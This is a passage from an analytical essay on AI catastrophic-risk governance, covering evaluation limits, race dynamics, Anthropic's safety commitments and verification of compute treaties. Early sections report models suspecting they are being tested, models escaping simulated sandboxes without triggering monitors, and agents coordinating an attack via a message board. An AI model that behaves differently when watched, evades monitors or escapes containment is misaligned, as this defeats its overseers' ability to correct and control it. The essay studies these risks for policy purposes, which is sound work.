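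METR had much better access for its second review, in November, which covered AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on July 15. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic has since said that it has met the threshold. The limits on AI abilities that reassured METR in October may therefore not last long.

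The October review probably matters more to the wider debate than any single incident. People who think ordinary care is enough can accept its conclusion about present models. But if those models are safe mostly because they are weak, their safety isn't evidence that careful methods will keep stronger models safe.

### Why low rates in tests may not last

A model that rarely fails can still fail many times if it is used heavily. If a company runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day could fail as many as 3,000 times a day. Most failures would be trivial, and monitors would catch some of the rest, but a dangerous one might be too rare to have appeared in the tests.

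Agents can also cause more trouble together than separately. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of the total, and the 700 that joined the attack were at most about 3.5%. Many of the others may never have had a chance to join, but a few percent were enough to cause trouble once the agents could share what they had found.

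Falling rates also matter less if the models become much more capable at the same time. To cause a catastrophe, a model has to attempt one and succeed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a dangerous attempt falls from 40% to 4%, while the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The overall risk would then be ten times as high, even though the model was much better behaved. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own risk assessment is that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

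These calculations assume that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, which is increasingly doubtful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an early version of Mythos considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown, where testers most need a natural response. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases when AISI tested it. The tests were different, so the two figures show the trend only roughly.

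Suppose a company runs 1,000 alignment tests on such a model and sees no failures, but the model suspects a test in 960 of them. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. With no failures in 40 runs, its true failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test could still be as high as about 7%. The model may behave just as well either way, since it can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. But running more tests can't establish that unless the company can make them harder to recognise.

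The institute recommends that developers rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and good handling of incidents. This is sensible, but live monitoring has problems too. Developers commonly have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning, and step in when something looks wrong. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

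According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology, GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take such a student about six minutes. The more a model can do without writing, the less a monitor learns by reading what it writes. The Hugging Face investigators understood the agents' motives largely because the agents had written them down.

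AISI also asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version lacked its usual safeguards but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

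AISI measured how well the model could escape when asked, but not how often it would try unprompted. A developer could therefore make its models less inclined to escape while they became better at escaping unnoticed. Whether that would be progress depends on how reliable the models' restraint is, which testers find much harder to measure than the ability to escape.

### What optimists reply

Optimists can reasonably answer that each new model lets developers check whether good behaviour has carried over to more capable systems. Biased reasoning, for example, became less common in Anthropic's models even as they grew more capable. If alignment methods were about to fail, trends like this one would probably show early signs, unless the models were deliberately hiding them.

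Testers can also make their tests more realistic. When researchers simulated the work of AI coding agents, models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did little better than chance at telling the simulations from real use. Newer models may be better at spotting tests, but developers can base tests on real tasks and study what models do in ordinary use.

Karnofsky expected careful companies to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up and thought they might succeed anyway. Much of 2026 fits that description. Agents did alarming things while they were still too weak to do much damage, and the organisations responsible investigated, published their findings and changed their methods. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that many of the failures had ordinary causes, such as an open connection or a badly built test, which normal security work can fix whatever the model's aims are. METR's view that today's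 safety comes from limited capability wouldn't bother them much either, because they would rather limit what an AI system can reach than depend on its aims being good.

These replies are stronger for the next generation of models than for superintelligence. They also depend on developers noticing their mistakes quickly. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its incidents and eleven to notice the gap in its classifiers. If AI makes research much faster, a company could train several new models in that time, each with help from a predecessor whose problems nobody had found. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress in capabilities has already outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

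Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could become good enough if the world mainly needs well-run companies that care about safety, but that the situation is grim for everyone if the problem requires much more than that. In 2026 Anthropic often fixed the faults it found, but that doesn't show whether such a company would find the faults that matter most.

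## Whether competition defeats careful developers

A company that fixed every fault in its own models would still be exposed to the faults in other developers' models. An overview by AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme, gives reasons to expect that at least one developer will deploy a dangerous system. If many developers judge the same uncertain evidence, some could easily conclude wrongly that their system is safe. Whoever deploys first also gets all the benefits of doing so but bears only a small part of the added risk.

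### The weakest link

Suppose six developers each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others (the figures are invented). The chance that all six avoid one is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so the total risk is about 17%. If one developer became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to about 14%.

Extra care does the most good at the least careful developer. If five developers each carry a 1% risk and a sixth carries 20%, the total risk is about 24%. Eliminating the risk from the first five would lower the total to 20%, while halving the risk from the sixth would lower it to about 14%.

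The risks probably aren't independent, though. Developers use similar training methods and hire each other's staff, so a hidden flaw in one company's alignment work may well exist at the others. In the extreme case, all six would fail in the same circumstances, and the total risk would be only 3%. If one company then made only its own models safe, the total risk would stay at 3%, because the other five would still fail together. But if it found the shared flaw and published a fix that everyone used, it could remove the risk entirely.

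A careful company might also protect the world from the other developers, as Karnofsky hopes. Suppose one of the six developers still carries a 3% risk, but its AI systems would stop half the catastrophes the other five would cause. The total risk is then about 10%, compared with 14% if that company did not exist. It would need to stop only about one in five of the others' catastrophes to offset the risk it adds.

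That calculation assumes the careful company doesn't make its rivals more careless. A comment in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that Anthropic's presence slightly increases the pressure on OpenAI to rush its products. If such pressure raised each rival's risk from 3% to 4%, the careful company would have to stop about two in five catastrophes to break even.

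*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of its delay, and a reader's comment below the post defends staying in the race with a similar calculation. If things have roughly an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. If Anthropic would get there first half the time, staying in would give the world a 70% chance, and competition from Anthropic would have to cut its rivals' 60% to 40% to cancel the benefit. If Anthropic would get there first only one time in five, a fall to 55% would be enough. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company that is likely to win than for one that is trailing.

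### The race as a game

Whether developers would slow down together depends on what each gains by racing. Suppose two developers, or two countries, each choose to race or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, they share the benefits of AI that arrives later, which is worth 8 to each. A catastrophe costs each of them 10, and each developer that races adds the same amount of risk. With these invented figures, a developer can expect the following:

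| Risk added by each racer | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8 | 9 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 15% | 8 | 7 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 30% | 8 | 4 | −4 | −3 |

At 5%, a developer does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 9 rather than 8 if the other holds back, and 3.5 rather than −0.5 if the other races. So both race and get 3.5, although each would get 8 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is unreliable because each developer gains by breaking it.

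At a risk of 15%, a developer does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. Neither side wants to cheat on an agreement that it expects the other to keep. At 30%, holding back is better even if the other side races. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10%, and at 25% racing stops being the better choice whatever the other side does.

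A stag hunt can still end in a race if the players don't trust each other. At 15%, a developer should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. At 20%, it needs to be only one-third sure. People who are more worried about AI can therefore accept an agreement with weaker guarantees.

Each developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, so one unconvinced developer is enough to keep a worried one racing. Suppose one developer puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will race. The second would much prefer that both held back, but with its rival racing, it expects −1 from racing and −2 from holding back, so it races too.

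*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because people may overestimate what the winner gains and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. A risky investment that nobody can undo is normally worth delaying, but if the winner gains a large enough advantage, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. In the paper's model, the players then race however large the catastrophe might be.

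Changing one assumption in the table would make the danger of a catastrophe irrelevant to a developer's choice. If a second racer added no risk, a catastrophe would be equally likely whether or not the developer joined its rival in racing, so joining would be best at any level of risk. A company that says "somebody will build it anyway" is making roughly this assumption, which is more plausible for a company far behind the leaders than for one whose progress sets the pace.

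### How much safety a race leaves

Real developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

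A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a little safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

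*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity reduce safety. A larger *µ* increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The risks of disaster below follow from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
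| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, much as the hypothetical company can spend three months on its six log edits but not four. If two teams know they are level, they will take almost no precautions.

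The model assumes that safety always reduces speed, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that nobody can make an agreement, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The result also doesn't mean that AI companies should hide everything, because the dangerous information in the model is about capability, whereas an outside evaluator could also report on a company's precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs, and they recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust.

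### Whether developers want to slow down

Competitive pressure matters less if developers don't think they are in danger. Karnofsky told Wiblin in July 2025 that he finds it "really weird" to describe AI as a coordination problem in which everyone wishes they could go slower. He thinks too many people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He suspects some would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of creating the most successful business ever.

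He expects that if Anthropic announced a slowdown, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He thinks AI development would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He accepts that people shouldn't litter, because the world would be cleaner if everyone who thought like them stopped littering. But he sees very little connection between his own decision to leave the race and anyone else's.

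This is a convenient view for someone who works at Anthropic, but it's a factual claim that later events partly test. In September 2026, the heads of the biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace. Karnofsky may have been wrong about them, or the attack on Hugging Face may have changed their minds. They may also have endorsed it because they gave up nothing by doing so. Google DeepMind's continued use of self-improvement doesn't show whether it feels trapped or sees no danger, since either kind of developer would keep racing until there was an agreement. A better test would be whether these companies accept a limit that binds all of them.

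In April, before the endorsements, Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, asked what made coordination so difficult in *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026). She observed that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all call AI a huge and imminent risk while apparently giving in to the arms race. She asked whether the other people they needed would really refuse if the four decided together to pause, and whether they couldn't work out how to check on each other. She accepted that one of those other people is the leader of China, but asked whether none of the executives had his phone number or anything he wanted. She noted that they are rich and unusually capable, and that one was on a team that won a world championship in the negotiation game Diplomacy, and she didn't think they were trying very hard.

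Grace was right that part of the problem was easy, since the other three publicly agreed with Amodei within hours of his essay's publication. But nearly three months later they still hadn't agreed on a limit, so the hard part seems to be the details she expected them to sort out. They would have to decide what to limit and how to prove compliance, and competition law makes even some discussions risky. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that the race can't slow down, and calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to take part. Still, three months without a deal is weak evidence that a deal is impossible, especially if Grace is right about how little effort the executives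 had made before.

The problems Karnofsky and Grace describe would need different remedies. If developers want to slow down but feel trapped, a credible agreement could be nearly enough. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that once competition is limited, developers' wish to stay alive may lead them to invest enough in safety. If some developers see no danger, an agreement among the worried ones leaves the others free to race, and somebody has to persuade or force them to stop.

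### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and then spreading them through "market-like forces". He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main evidence comes from hiring. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have given it as their reason. He sees something similar with customers and the media.

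The mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers can matter a great deal to an AI company. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check how often this happened or whether the rivals changed anything important.

Safety frameworks are an easier example to check. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since built classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. Lawmakers have since drawn on these frameworks, so one company's voluntary practice can become a legal requirement for companies that would not have chosen it.

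Anthropic also acknowledges that it had hoped evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, but that the evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't easily argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

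Some precautions are too hard for any company to take on its own. The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible". RAND thinks reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

The race to the top has therefore worked best for safety measures that cost some money but hardly slow a company down, such as writing a safety framework or building a classifier. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones is a harder test, because a rival that copies it loses time. Amodei also admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has the most influence over others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

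### What happened to the promises

A common view is that AI developers won't keep any voluntary promise under pressure from investors, rivals and China. Anthropic provides the best evidence for this, partly because it publishes a list of the changes to its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

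Anthropic then weakened the policy in several steps. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. On May 14, it decided that its next security standard didn't have to protect models against sophisticated insiders, or against employees working under the control of a foreign state. It began applying that standard the same month. The company argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal the model. That argument is reasonable, but relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

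Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. But it adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise because it expected the competitive pressure to become too strong, and it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

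Besides competition, Anthropic cited its ambiguous evidence, the political climate and security requirements that it couldn't meet alone. A company with no rivals would have had some of these problems too. Still, Anthropic made its new commitments depend so heavily on competitors that competition was probably a large part of the reason.

Developers have kept other promises. Anthropic introduced the biological and chemical weapons safeguards that its policy required, and says it did so at reasonable cost. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training, although no law required it. New shareholders didn't prevent Anthropic's six-week delay, which it announced eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay.

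Some people doubt that the delay is real. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, a reader asks whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a deception that public. Embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what it did.

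If the delay is genuine, the claim that competition breaks every promise is too strong. Companies have kept promises that required little sacrifice, and they have accepted delays shorter than their lead. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead and at most a quarter of Anthropic's usual lead over Chinese developers. Nobody has yet slowed down long enough to test whether fear of China would end a delay. The promise Anthropic abandoned was open-ended and could have required it to wait years while others caught up. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* would roughly predict this pattern.

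Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary action is enough. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

Anthropic has promised that, until there is a law, it will be careful if others are. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model past the automated research threshold, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed those competitors' overall precautions, and delay its own development until it can. If only one competitor has a better safety measure, and it would be no more burdensome for Anthropic to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

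Promises like these suit a stag hunt, where a developer is willing to hold back if it is confident that the others will too. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the stronger promise. If every company adopted the same policy, they could all follow it by being careful together, but they could also all race without breaking it, because each could point out that the others hadn't made their models safe yet.

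## What an agreement would have to contain and how it could be checked

An agreement would have to ensure that one careless company can't release Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors' precautions. It would need to define what is prohibited, give each party a way to check whether the others are complying, and set consequences for violations. How hard this is depends mostly on how much the agreement restricts.

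### Six levels of cooperation

Proposals for cooperation run from sharing news of accidents to stopping development everywhere.

| Level | Parties | What they restrict | What they must be able to check | Whom it would satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channels | Companies and governments, including the American and Chinese governments | Only secrecy about accidents | Whether others report serious incidents | People who trust ordinary care |
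| Shared safety standards | Frontier developers and their regulators | Training, internal use or release without agreed precautions | Tests, monitoring and security inside each company | Most people who trust ordinary care. Supporters of pacing would see it as a first step |
| Coordinated pausing by companies | The leading developers, with their governments' permission | New training runs, or research using the newest models, for weeks or months | How each company uses its computing power | Supporters of pacing, for a while |
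| US-China pacing deal | Both governments, on behalf of their companies | How fast AI becomes more capable | Declared data centres in both countries, and whether there are undeclared ones | Supporters of pacing, and the AI Futures Project if the deal lasts for years |
| One joint developer | Many governments, running a single project | All frontier development outside the project | The project itself, and whether it has secret rivals | Supporters of pacing who trust whoever runs it |
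| Global halt | The United States, China and nearly every other country | Large training runs, and research that would make them unnecessary | Chips, data centres and researchers everywhere | MIRI |

Governments could start on the lower levels soon. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, describe one possible path to it. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and give each other notice of large training runs. Once a year, they would confidentially disclose what their most important AI systems can do and where they run.

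An incident channel alone would help the hypothetical company with its six edited logs, because its rivals could search their own test runs for the same behaviour. But it wouldn't give the company more time to find the cause.

Checking is much harder at the fourth level than at the third. Companies that agree to pause can let evaluators into known data centres. A deal between rival governments also requires evidence that no banned work is happening anywhere else. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most resources together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a deal that covered only those five would probably leave most of it unchecked.

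Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with American regulation anyway and extend it abroad later. They argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal.

A joint developer would be about as hard to check as a halt, because everyone outside the project would have to stop. The governments involved would also have to agree on who controls what it builds. MIRI thinks that such a project would probably still kill everyone if it started now. But Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting a halt, so for them a joint developer (the fifth level) might come after a halt (the sixth).

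### Checking a slowdown among companies

The most detailed plan for the third level limits how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power this way. Under the plan, that share might fall to 20%, while the share used to serve customers would rise from 19% to 51%. The company could therefore keep earning money from its chips during the slowdown.

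Larsen and Dean would have each company log every job run on its chips, who started it, and what code and data it used. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group, and an outside auditor would check them.

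They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. The cap's effect is limited because it is a share of a growing total. Going from 66% to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut, but if a company's computing power doubled every seven months, as the world's has been doing, 15% of it would equal the original 66% after about 15 months.

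Companies would also have reasons to cheat, and could do so by renting chips elsewhere or describing capabilities research as something else. Larsen and Dean concede the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

The effect of an agreement would depend heavily on what it counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Under that rule, if a company studied its model's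 edits to logs, some of that safety research might count against its allowance for capabilities work.

Some of the record-keeping an agreement would require has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI does, and how well people can oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

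### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published the fullest draft agreement for a global halt in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the older treaties they borrow from, and Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as guesses. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions, and both countries would have to agree. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

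The central limits are on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | Anyone may do it without permission |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written permission |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology |
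| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The main ban starts slightly below the level of good models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit on further training is stricter because developers have already published the weights of many larger models. Governments can't take those weights back, but they can try to stop people from making the models much more capable.

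To enforce the limits, each country would register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities under constant monitoring. Each country would submit its register within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

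Sixteen H100s would need two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster too small to require registration isn't much use for a banned training run. It is more useful for improving an existing model, because it could exceed the treaty's limit on further training in about ten weeks, unmonitored. The timetable also looks optimistic, since the treaty gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the size limit, but an appendix expects the smallest ones to take two years.

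The research ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

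Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking the critical ones seems possible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few of them with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to AI. A ban would probably slow research a lot by making it illegal and unfashionable, but it is hard to see how inspectors could be sure it had stopped.

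A country that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council could demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. That party would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

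A "challenge inspection" lets inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agrees unanimously. The United States or China could therefore veto a search of its own territory, or a finding that it had attacked someone without good reason. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries investigate with their own intelligence services and giving them everything the technical body learns. But if American intelligence suspected a Chinese site and China refused an inspection, the United States would have to choose between accepting the refusal and escalating.

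Countries that stayed out couldn't buy AI chips or the machines that make them from members, whereas members could have both under supervision, which gives most countries a good reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could attack a non-member that tried to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special case because of its disputed status. It already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

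A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so, and their departure would matter most.

### Finding chips and checking their use

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, separates the technical means of checking from the rules and institutions behind them. It considers only whether the technical means can work, and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems may decide which methods governments accept, because the most dependable methods involve letting foreigners into data centres.

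Chip factories are the easiest place to begin inspections. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could still track most new chips from the time they are made.

Existing chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They rate how useful different methods would be for checking whether another country has declared all its clusters. The middle column below gives the smallest cluster size, in H100 equivalents, at which they call a method very useful.

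| Method | Smallest cluster | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | Governments already have them |
| Monitoring electricity use | 10,000 | Possible now, though inspectors would have to visit other heavy users, such as aluminium smelters |
| Physical inspection | 100 | Possible as soon as governments grant access |
| Sales and supply records | 16 | Records exist, but smuggling leaves gaps |
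| Watching the black market | 16 | Needs dedicated intelligence work |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Needs safe channels, legal protection and offers of asylum |
| Tracking chips through their firmware | None | Current chips lack the software, and owners could refuse to install it |

Satellites and electricity records would therefore reveal the biggest data centres but miss many smaller ones that could still break the rules. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Inspectors would mostly need sales records, smuggling investigations or informants to find it.

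*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even if a cheater split its project among many small clusters. It also suggests asking suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment what they sold and to whom. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure the chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, which many data centres already have. It notes that export controls make the job easier by keeping chips in fewer countries. That is a reason to keep the controls, as Amodei wants, although it would be harder to persuade China to accept a treaty that left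 it permanently short of chips.

Inspectors must then find out what the chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could stop it from training anything large while still letting it serve customers. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

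Eventually, chips might report or limit their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since then. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to be on site.

Slow cables can't solve the problem of AI that does research. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. By late 2026, Anthropic had said that its models were dramatically speeding up its research. A data centre that trained nothing could now run thousands of AI researchers looking for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to know what those models were working on, which would mean reading a company's most valuable secrets or trusting another AI system to read them.

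### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

A fixed limit on training compute controls capabilities less over time, because as algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts different benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had not been tested on the same ones, and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years, a developer who stayed within the limit could achieve what would once have taken about 36 times as much computation.

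Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold improvement each year. The table applies both rates to their limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Years after the limit takes effect | What 10²⁴ operations could then match, at threefold a year | The same at sixfold a year | Limit that would hold capability constant at sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
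| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

By the third year, the ban would have to start below 10²² operations, which 16 unregistered H100s can carry out in about a week.

The research ban is meant to keep algorithms from improving this fast, but it would have to work extremely well. If it reduced the yearly improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold (an invented figure), then after about 11 years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would still allow models that now take 10²⁶. MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades.

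The 36-fold figure may be too high for a limit this low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A strict limit would deprive developers of some of these gains, but it would also encourage them to look for methods that work well on a small scale.

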